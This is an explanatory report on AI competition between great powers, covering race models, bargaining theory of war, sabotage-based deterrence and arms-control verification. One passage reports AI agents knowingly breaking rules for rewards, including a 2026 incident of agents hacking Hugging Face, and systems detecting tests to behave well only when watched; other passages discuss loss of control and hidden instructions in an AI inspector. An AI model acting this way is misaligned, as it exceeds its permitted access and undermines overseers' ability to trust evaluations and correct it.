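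Critics compare the case for focusing on extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every ordinary problem. People do not set priorities that way in practice, and they spend relatively little on protection from asteroids because a strike is unlikely. Policies meant to reduce extinction risk can also worsen other problems. Restricting the open release of AI models might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but it might also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate it.

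Richards and colleagues argue against fears of a rogue superintelligence, but much of their argument supports concern about weaker systems. They accept that AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system could kill millions, and think flawed, limited AI is more likely than superintelligence to cause such a disaster. They also list cybersecurity and military misuse among the problems that deserve more attention. People who regard pre-AGI AI as an existential risk factor can agree with all of this, and would add that the chance of permanent damage makes these problems more urgent and that work on them also helps people alive today.

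It is also unclear whether concern about catastrophe displaces other work. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, funders including the US Department of Defense and Anthropic have given millions of dollars in grants to scores of studies of AI's tendency toward nuclear war. To show that this was a distraction, critics would need evidence that the money, or the time of researchers and legislators, would otherwise have gone to the harms they consider more pressing.

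Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may find promising drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Fearon makes a similar point about weapons. Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, an army needs factories to build the drones and has to make thousands of decisions before it can use them well. If armed forces adopt AI this slowly, their rivals have time to notice and adapt.

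Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning the models or trying to keep them out of the wrong hands is not enough. They call resilience the most neglected defence. For instance, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from hackers, whatever tools they use. Kapoor and colleagues also see existing institutions as a source of stability, though they think many need serious reform.

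Slow institutions also delay defence. A criminal gang can start using a new hacking tool within days, long before many hospitals repair the flaw it exploits. Competition can also make institutions hurry. Miles Brundage, who argues in the RAND collection that unrestrained competition over AI invites disaster, reports that by 2025 leading companies typically allowed days or weeks for outside safety tests. Two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage acknowledges that better procedures explain part of the change. Researchers could usefully record how soon attackers, defenders and armed forces each begin to use a new AI capability. If attackers are regularly months ahead, slow institutions add to the risk.

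### Is it an arms race?

Leech and colleagues think "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition over AI. Only a minority of the capabilities that states and companies pursue are entirely military. Weapons do not make an economy more productive, so two countries that match each other's missiles may both end up poorer, whereas both can become richer if they use AI to run better factories. Leech and colleagues instead describe a contest in which success brings further success, so the leaders take most of the gains. The name matters because a government that believes it is in an arms race may accept dangers that it would never accept for economic growth.

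The objection accurately describes most AI, but a mostly civilian technology can still cause a security dilemma. The overlap between civilian and military AI may even make the dilemma worse, since a state cannot easily tell whether its rival's new data centre is for civilian or military use. Leech and colleagues themselves warn that military AI could upset nuclear deterrence and lead to unintended escalation.

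Politicians may also create a race by acting as if they were in one. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation from a US congressional commission for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Spending could help show whether this is a commercial contest or an arms race. Investment should follow customers and profits in a commercial contest, but in an arms race it should rise when a rival reveals a new military system, even if there is no money to be made.

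## The view that the main danger is a race to general intelligence

Some researchers agree that existing AI strains relations between states, but think the worst result would be a hurried attempt to build AGI or superintelligence. In their view, the lasting harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack may be the mistrust it creates, because distrustful rivals are less likely to slow down together when a new system looks dangerous.

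### Why haste could matter more than weapons

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the dangers using Ord's estimates for this century, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Ord's guess that great-power war accounts for a tenth of all existential risk is consistent with these estimates. That share is at least one percentage point, or ten times the estimate for nuclear war, so most of the risk from great-power war must come by other routes. In one that McAleese describes, worsening relations make states compete harder over technology and make it harder for them to cooperate on safety.

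McAleese guessed that each extra year of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would cut the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. Delay also has a downside, because an aligned superintelligence might protect people from engineered pathogens and other new dangers. All these figures are personal judgements, and someone who doubts that AGI is near or dangerous would rank the risks differently.

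Rendall and colleagues complain that scholars of international relations have focused on narrow AI and neglected what could follow it. They see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The country that starts the race may lose it, the fear of losing may cause a war, and whoever finishes first may lose control of what they built, in which case no country wins.

A race makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research, draws money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy. The least cautious developer may also finish first, however careful the others are. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of rewards, citing reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Advanced systems can often detect tests, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence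 of good behaviour elsewhere. These examples show that AI well short of AGI can be hard to control, but they don't establish how likely a superintelligence would be to escape.

Rendall's two co-authors made part of this case in an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI*. They note that much safety research tries to find out whether a system is dangerous, which does little good if competition prevents the developer from stopping. And if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

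### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies these pressures with a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is larger, winning depends more on capability and less on skimping on safety.

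A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, its rival could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.6. The rival would do so, because winning would be worth almost 0.6 to it and losing only 0.5. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.8. The rival would then have to go below 0.4 to win, which would be worth less to it than the 0.4 it gets from losing (0.8 × 0.5). The leader wins, with a 20% chance of disaster.

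If enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing to the rival, which will accept almost any risk in order to win. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. In general, when both teams know each other's capabilities:

leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The weaker team never wins in these examples, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader careless.

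The table shows the effect of knowledge, which is more surprising. It applies the model's formulas to two teams with µ = 2 and averages over all their possible capabilities.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 23% | 42% |

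For a team that knows nothing about capabilities, a small cut in safety isn't worth making, because it would make any victory more dangerous but change the result only if the race were very close. If the team knows the race is close, it also knows that the cut could decide it. But more knowledge does not always increase the danger. With µ = 1 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capabilities and 42% if they also know each other's. Extra teams usually increase the risk. With µ = 2, enmity 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%.

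Under this model, pre-AGI AI could raise existential risk without causing a war. Cyberattacks and autonomous weapons might increase enmity. Hacking tools might let a team see how close a rival is, or steal the leader's work and narrow the gap. In the example with enmity 0.5, narrowing the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. Nobody has measured enmity or capability on these scales, so the model is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

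### Safety, speed and second place

McAleese gives some support to the assumption that safety slows development, noting that engineers built a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but nobody has yet generated electricity from controlled fusion. However, a reader commented in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. Customers won't buy an agent that deletes their files, so competition should encourage ordinary reliability. But competition gives developers less reason to pay for protection against rare disasters, especially if most of the harm would fall on other people.

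The model also assumes that one team wins everything. According to *Against racing to AGI*, a very advanced AI might let its owner dominate a country with today's technology, but not one that is only slightly behind. Followers can often catch up cheaply by copying or stealing a leader's models. The paper places AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, on which only level 5 would stop a determined, well-funded state. If second place is tolerable, enmity in the model is low. In the two-team example, the leader could take every precaution once enmity fell to 0.4. But governments that believe the winner will take everything may cut corners, even if they are wrong.

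Finally, the teams choose their level of safety once and cannot make agreements, so the result about knowledge doesn't by itself count against arms inspections. An inspection should slow a race if it shows that a rival has stopped work, but might speed it up if it shows that the rival is two months behind. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

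### The case for racing

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission, which advises Congress, wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give national priority to the equipment they need. All 12 members, from both parties, approved the report. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) quoted the view that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

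Asked about the danger of losing control in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Commissioner Michael Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but preferred that the American government, rather than the Chinese, have AGI. He also thought the United States should expect China to surprise it, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried more about complacency than about weak regulation. The commission's next annual report also warned that whoever led in quantum technology and AI would "control the encryption of the digital economy", according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

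People can favour racing even if they think AGI is dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes a race, gives an example. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build it, but an agreement that reduced the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision.

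Supporters of racing also expect AGI to cure diseases and make people richer, and some think researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by working with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let America slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. The two-team model partly supports this. With enmity at 0.5, doubling the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.8 removes the risk. But if the effort to pull ahead doubles enmity, the risk stays at 20%. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would do nothing while America pulled ahead, or that Washington would use its lead for safety.

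It is also uncertain whether China is racing to AGI. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, said in 2024 that it was, in remarks published by ThePrint. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI and that AGI is not their goal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's working paper *Two Loops* (2026) describes an advantage that China could gain by using AI throughout manufacturing and collecting the data this produces. American limits on computing power for training might not prevent this. None of this rules out a later Chinese race to AGI, and an American crash programme could help cause one.

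### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival would then have a strong reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeded. The rival might hold back if it did not understand the danger, but then it would not be racing. It might also hold back if it did not know how far the project had advanced, but large data centres are hard to hide. If it held back because it expected to win, the race would be close, and America would have no lead to use for safety work.

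The other problems arise even if nobody attacks. A system would have to advance extremely fast to give its makers a decisive advantage over rivals who are also improving their AI, and the makers would have little time to learn how to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, even in a country that joined the race to protect democracy.

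This argument works best against people who expect a sudden and total victory, and less well against those who expect gradual progress and want a lead for economic reasons. Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments are rational and well informed when they predict that states could agree to stop, so confused or reckless leaders would weaken their case for cooperation.

The table shows how *Against racing to AGI* scores the possible outcomes for one state, first as supporters of racing see them and then after accounting for the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation.

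| Outcome | Supporters of racing | *Against racing to AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 5 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of scores, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With the second, it does better by racing only if its rival races too, which makes this a trust dilemma. In that case, the state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will hold back too.

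Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work. That conclusion depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone, and the scores in the table show only the order of the outcomes. If the last score were −19 instead of 0, the order would be the same, but the state would need to be about 91% confident that its rival would hold back too. Checks might also become harder. Inspectors can look for huge data centres today, but better algorithms could eventually make them unnecessary.

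### Present dangers or the road to AGI

People who think the race is the main danger want more alignment research and limits on the most advanced systems. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share what they learn about safety even without a treaty, just as America told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. People more worried about present systems would have diplomats and engineers work on crisis hotlines, autonomous weapons and network defences. A treaty on superintelligence would leave much of that work undone. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all AI is impossible, so military drones and automated cyberwarfare would need separate agreements.

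Some measures serve both purposes. Better security at AI companies keeps dangerous tools from criminals and makes it harder for a rival to catch up by theft. McAleese recommends keeping the peace because it is likely to help however AI develops. The priorities conflict when a government has to decide whether to slow development of the most advanced models, since its armed forces and network defenders may want those models as soon as possible.

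The choice also depends on how much the work can reduce each risk. On Ord's figures, halving the direct existential risk from nuclear war would remove 0.05 percentage points of risk. Work on AGI would match that by reducing the risk from unaligned AI by one part in 200. For someone who puts the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 1,000, work on AGI would have to halve that risk to achieve the same reduction.

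## Does competition over AI make war between great powers more likely?

All three views of pre-AGI AI depend partly on whether competition over it makes great powers more likely to fight. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why states go to war, and it suggests two main ways in which AI could make war more likely. The historical evidence is weaker, because wars between great powers are rare and usually have several causes.

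### Why states fight when war is so costly

War destroys things that one side or the other could have kept. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this as the central puzzle. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that result beforehand and avoid the destruction. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the two sides couldn't settle on a deal that both preferred, not just that each side hoped to gain from fighting or that no world government existed to stop them.

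Suppose two states dispute a territory. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, which would cost each state the equivalent of 15% of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 35% of the territory to each state (50 − 15), so both do better with any division that gives each more than 35%. A higher cost of war would widen the range of divisions that both prefer to fighting.

Now suppose each state believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each values war at 55% of the territory and will accept nothing less, but the two demands add up to 110%, and no division can satisfy both. In general, there is no deal when:

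(A's estimate of its own chance + B's estimate of its own chance − 100%) > (A's cost + B's cost)

In the example, the two states' estimates of their chances add up to 140%, which is 40 points above the possible total, while the costs come to only 30 points. At least one state must be overestimating its chances, but neither knows which.

The other obstacle is trust. Two states may agree about who would win a war and still fail to make a deal, because one of them will have a reason to break it later. Fearon also considers disputes over something indivisible, such as a throne, but he finds this explanation less convincing, since states can pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns.

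People sometimes describe AGI as an indivisible prize, which only one country can win. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are really problems of trust. If the first country to build AGI could bind itself to share the benefits and leave its rivals alone, they would have much less reason to fight over who finished first.

### Strength that nobody can count

Fearon explains why two states that disagree about their strength often don't compare their evidence, even though they could in principle. A weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so its rival has no reason to believe what it says. A strong state may also have secrets that stop being useful once it reveals them.

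Fearon's main example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan too weak to attack. Japanese leaders had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about the quality of their own largely untested army. They would have preferred a deal, but the Russians would not have believed a mere claim that Japan was strong enough to win, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

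AI could make such disagreements more common. States can use satellites to count bombers and missile silos, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting", and tests of what it can do are imprecise. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. The rival would be in Japan's position, because it could not prove that it had access to an air-defence network, for instance, without helping the defenders shut it out. It therefore could not use this advantage in negotiations.

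Fearon also gives a reason to doubt that secret weapons often cause wars between rational leaders. If they did, diplomatic records should show leaders becoming less confident of victory when an opponent refused to back down, since the refusal would suggest hidden strength. He knew of no clear case. Leaders often changed their minds about how much an opponent cared about a dispute, but not about who would win. This suggests that governments would misjudge AI less because rivals keep secrets than because the technology is complicated and few generals have seen it used in a major war.

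Nuclear weapons limit the danger. The left side of the formula can never exceed 100%, so if each state expects war to do it damage worth more than half of what is at stake, some deal is better for both than war, however confident they are of winning. A nuclear war over an island would do each side damage worth many times the value of the island. Two nuclear powers would fight over one only if their leaders also made some other mistake, such as believing that the war would stay small or that the enemy would give in. AI could encourage that mistake if it seemed to offer a quick victory.

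### Fear of a stronger rival

A state may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose B has a 60% chance of winning a war today and would suffer losses equal to 15% of the prize, so fighting now is worth 45% of the prize to B. Its rival, A, is growing stronger. Once B's chances have fallen, A will offer B no more than B could get by fighting then.

A wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it offers B concessions. Suppose a tenth of the prize's total value to B comes from this year's benefits and the rest from all later years. Even if A gives B everything this year, B gets only 10% of the total value, and it has no reason to believe promises about later years. The table applies Fearon's model to four cases.

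| Fall in B's chance of winning | Best offer B can believe | Value to B of fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 55% in one year | 46% | 45% | Peace is possible |
| 60% to 50% in one year | 41.5% | 45% | B attacks |
| 60% to 50% over two years | 46% | 45% | Peace is possible |
| 60% to 20% in one year | 14.5% | 45% | B attacks |

In the second case, for example, fighting next year would be worth 35% to B, so the best believable offer is 10% plus nine-tenths of 35%. The same ten-point loss leads to war if it happens in one year but not if it takes two, because a slower decline gives A time to compensate B along the way. A faster shift in power is therefore more dangerous, even if it is no larger. States can adjust if AI shifts military power over decades, as railways and electricity did, but the declining side has a reason to act first if people expect a sudden leap.

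Neither state in the model is greedy or confused about the other's motives. B does not expect A to attack, but fights because it would dislike the peace that a stronger A could impose. Fearon thinks such fears helped cause the First World War. German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. He does not think this fear was enough to cause the war, but believes it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

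The threat of nuclear retaliation should also prevent most attacks of this kind. If war would do B damage equal to 60% of the prize's value, B gains nothing by fighting today and will accept any decline. But the damage matters only relative to what is at stake. A government that expects its rival's AI to end its independence has more at stake than an island, and it may accept risks that would otherwise seem mad.

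Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give up some of its new strength. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. The equivalent today would be to share chips or advanced models. American limits on the computing power available to China do the opposite. They may slow China's progress and so reassure Americans who fear being overtaken, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to think that time is against them, so each country can see itself as the one in decline.

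Another version of the problem arises when the side that attacks first has better odds of winning. If striking first would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, and being struck first would lower it to 35%, the 30-point gap leaves no room for a deal in the original example. Secret access to an enemy's networks could create such an advantage, because it lasts only until the enemy finds it. Fearon doubts that the temptation to strike first has ever been strong enough to cause a war by itself, since the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons, but a first-strike advantage still leaves less room for other mistakes.

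The theory shows whether AI might make war more or less likely, but not by how much. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, since they can also be present in many crises that end peacefully. He argues that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Would a state attack its rival's AI programme?

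Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of AI would lead to a preventive war. Politicians who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

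*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would tempt a state to attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, which summarised the research, the danger is greatest if leaders are convinced that AI will be very powerful. People who advise governments therefore face an awkward choice, because helping officials understand what advanced AI might do lets them prepare for it but may also make them readier to attack a rival who is close to building it.

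*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are right, or simply remain unconvinced, China has little reason to attack. But the paper also predicts that China will watch American AI closely, and says that American companies probably could not keep their technical progress secret. If the doubters changed their minds suddenly after an American breakthrough, there would be little time for diplomacy.

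### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using these fears as a deterrent. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and think the threat of sabotage could keep all states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

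The proposal includes a ladder of responses, so that a worried state need not go straight from complaint to war. Spying and covert interference are near the bottom, and physical attacks on data centres are near the top. States would tell one another in advance what would provoke each response. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their own successors with little human supervision.

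In terms of Fearon's model, sabotage gives a declining state a less destructive option than war. If B can delay A's progress, the balance of power shifts more slowly, and a deal that was impossible may become possible again. This works only if A's programme remains easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it will for now, because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt.

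Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of several critics Hendrycks and Khoja were answering, had questioned whether any country could gain a decisive lead, since America and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If they are wrong, sabotage would be a dangerous way to prevent a lead that no country could gain anyway.

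Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop racing. The state loses its programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it loses little more by racing, and the sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. The racing state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less alarming research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. All this assumes that its rivals interpret the signals correctly.

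David Abecassis, another critic, warned that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months or years under most projections, and that states could agree on earlier limits if the time turned out to be shorter.

Critics also worry about attacks based on poor intelligence. A government might mistake an ordinary data centre for the site of a breakthrough, or an ordinary breakdown for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, since frightened states would spy on and sabotage one another with or without an agreed doctrine. That reply is fair if states would sabotage one another anyway. If they wouldn't, a doctrine that makes attacks on data centres seem normal adds a new cause of crises, and could do so long before anyone builds AGI. The same data centres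 may also run software for banks, hospitals and armed forces, so the victim could easily mistake limited sabotage for the start of a wider attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, which is not a very encouraging precedent. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate an end to the programme have not succeeded so far. China, unlike Iran, could also retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

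Other researchers want to reduce the fear rather than use it for deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make sure it can avoid disaster whatever happens, rather than try to slow the race or win it regardless of the risks. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand. The strategy depends on defences that work and on the rival not mistaking them for preparations to attack.

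### Arms races and war

If AI competition resembles older arms races, their history might show how dangerous it is. Michael Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965, and used military spending figures to decide which had followed an arms race. Of the 28 that had, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Critics doubted that the difference could be so large, 82% against 4%. They objected to how Wallace identified arms races and to his sample, which divided the world wars into many pairs of countries and so counted the same war several times. Paul Diehl (1983) used different methods and found a much weaker pattern.

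| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Ended in war | Other disputes | Ended in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 13 | 3 (23%) | 73 | 9 (12%) |

The difference Diehl found between disputes with arms races and other disputes could easily be due to chance. If just one of the three arms-race disputes that led to war had ended peacefully, the rate of war would have fallen to 15%, close to the rate for other disputes.

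*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) compared the rival measures of arms races and the rival lists of disputes. In every combination, disputes were significantly more likely to end in war if the countries had been arming, and excluding the controversial world war pairs made little difference. Wallace seems to have been right about the direction of the relationship but to have greatly exaggerated its strength.

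Studies of this sort begin with countries that are already in a dispute, so their data leave out any arms race that deterred two states from entering a dispute at all. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, reduced this problem by studying rival states over long periods, including quiet years. They still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. The debate about deterrence continues, however, and the economists Benmelech and Monteiro have examined whether a military build-up increases tension in the short run but reduces conflict in the long run.

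It is harder to know whether arms races cause wars, because countries that hate and fear each other tend both to buy weapons and to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers should find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. If it is direct, new weapons make attack more attractive. If it is indirect, the build-up makes two countries more hostile, and the hostility leads to war. If it is spurious, an older quarrel causes both the arms race and the war, and ending the arms race would not help prevent the war.

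All three are possible for AI. Researchers cannot distinguish between them using the statistics, partly because the statistics measure military budgets. Private companies pay for much of the competition over AI, so a researcher using these methods might not count it as an arms race, even if it frightened governments as much as one.

### How often great powers fight

Over the past few centuries, great powers have fought one another about twice a century. The last time was in Korea, where American and Chinese soldiers fought until 1953. If the chance of a new war has stayed at 2% a year, there was a 23% chance of getting through the 73 years since without one, so the long peace could be luck.

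Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that the rate at which states use force against one another shows no clear downward trend since 1800. Steven Pinker had argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined. There are good reasons to think great powers have become more careful since they acquired nuclear weapons, but nuclear-armed states still sometimes fight each other. India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999, and Perry World House describes another conflict in May 2025 that lasted several days and included Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

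The table combines the two positions, a constant risk of 2% a year and a lower risk of 0.4% a year since 1953. It gives the chance of at least one great-power war from 2027 to 2100, after adjusting the reader's initial belief for the 73 years of peace. The final column shows the chance if AI raises the yearly risk by a tenth, which is an invented figure.

| Initial belief that the risk is still 2% a year | Belief after 73 years of peace | Chance of war by 2100 | Chance if AI adds a tenth to the yearly risk |
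|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 38% | 40% |
| 65% | 36% | 45% | 47% |
| 80% | 55% | 54% | 57% |

Even fairly optimistic readers should take the possibility of war between great powers seriously. *Great power conflict*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also calls the chance of such a war this century significant, and ranks the problem among the most important humanity will face as AI advances.

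The effect of AI in the table is small compared with the existing risk, but an increase of two or three percentage points would still matter for a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Researchers could not detect an effect of this size by counting wars, because a 10% increase on two wars a century is one extra war every 500 years. They will have to look for earlier signs, such as whether governments change their war plans or raise alert levels in response to a rival's progress in AI.

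Competition over AI might also increase the risk of war by reducing trade. Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that raising a pair of countries' economic interdependence from low to high cut their risk of a deadly dispute by 32%. Restrictions on chips and software would undo only a little of this reduction, since they affect a small part of the trade between America and China, but they could lead to wider restrictions. Trade is not a very dependable protection, though, since it was at a record level just before the First World War.

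### What AI adds to existing quarrels

Relations between the great powers would be bad in 2026 even without AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February with nothing to replace it. Perry World House blames this mainly on Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries that the US arsenal might be too small now that China is expanding its own. In May a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. The American plan for a much larger missile defence, which Donald Trump announced in January 2025, would alarm Russia and China even without the past decade's progress in computing.

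The tension from this deterioration has other causes, so it is not evidence of AI's influence. AI could still make things worse, since a crisis is more dangerous when arms control has already broken down. Without treaty limits, a government that fears AI might help a rival find or intercept its missiles can build more of them.

Taiwan is the clearest case in which AI raises the stakes of an old dispute. China claimed the island long before AI chips mattered, but Taiwan now produces a large share of the world's most advanced ones. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Fearon's model suggests this is because territory that makes its owner stronger is especially hard to bargain over, since each concession weakens the side that makes it in the next negotiation. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because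 it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. American leaders who think advanced chips will decide the balance of power may be unwilling to concede Taiwan for the same reason.

The chip factories could also discourage an attack. They are delicate, rely on foreign suppliers and might produce nothing for years after an invasion. China could gain an advantage by destroying them only if America depended on them more than China did. American restrictions on China's supply of chips make that more likely, because a country that cannot buy the chips loses less if the factories stop.

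The belief that there is an AI race comes partly from people who stand to gain from it. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to describe its work as a matter of national survival. If officials accept this description, they may treat a commercial product in Beijing as a military threat.

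AI could also help to reduce tension. Rendall and colleagues mention that it might produce enough economic growth to make some quarrels less important, and might even let states make binding promises. Such promises would directly address the problem of trust, but nobody has shown how they would work when governments can switch off their computers.

### Checking limits on AI

An agreement to limit AI would ease both of Fearon's problems if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Inspections would give each government a more accurate idea of the other's strength, and limits would slow the shifts in power that give a declining state a reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect wary rivals to accept a halt in development unless they can detect and stop cheating.

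Very large data centres are easy to find, but it is harder to learn what the computers inside are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja favour technology that confirms where advanced chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. In principle, an AI inspector could examine secret work, report only whether the work broke the rules, and delete the rest. Both countries would first have to trust the inspector, which might contain hidden instructions from whoever built it.

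Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that for many weapons, any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would also reveal too much to a potential attacker. AI is an especially difficult case because its civilian and military versions are so often the same.

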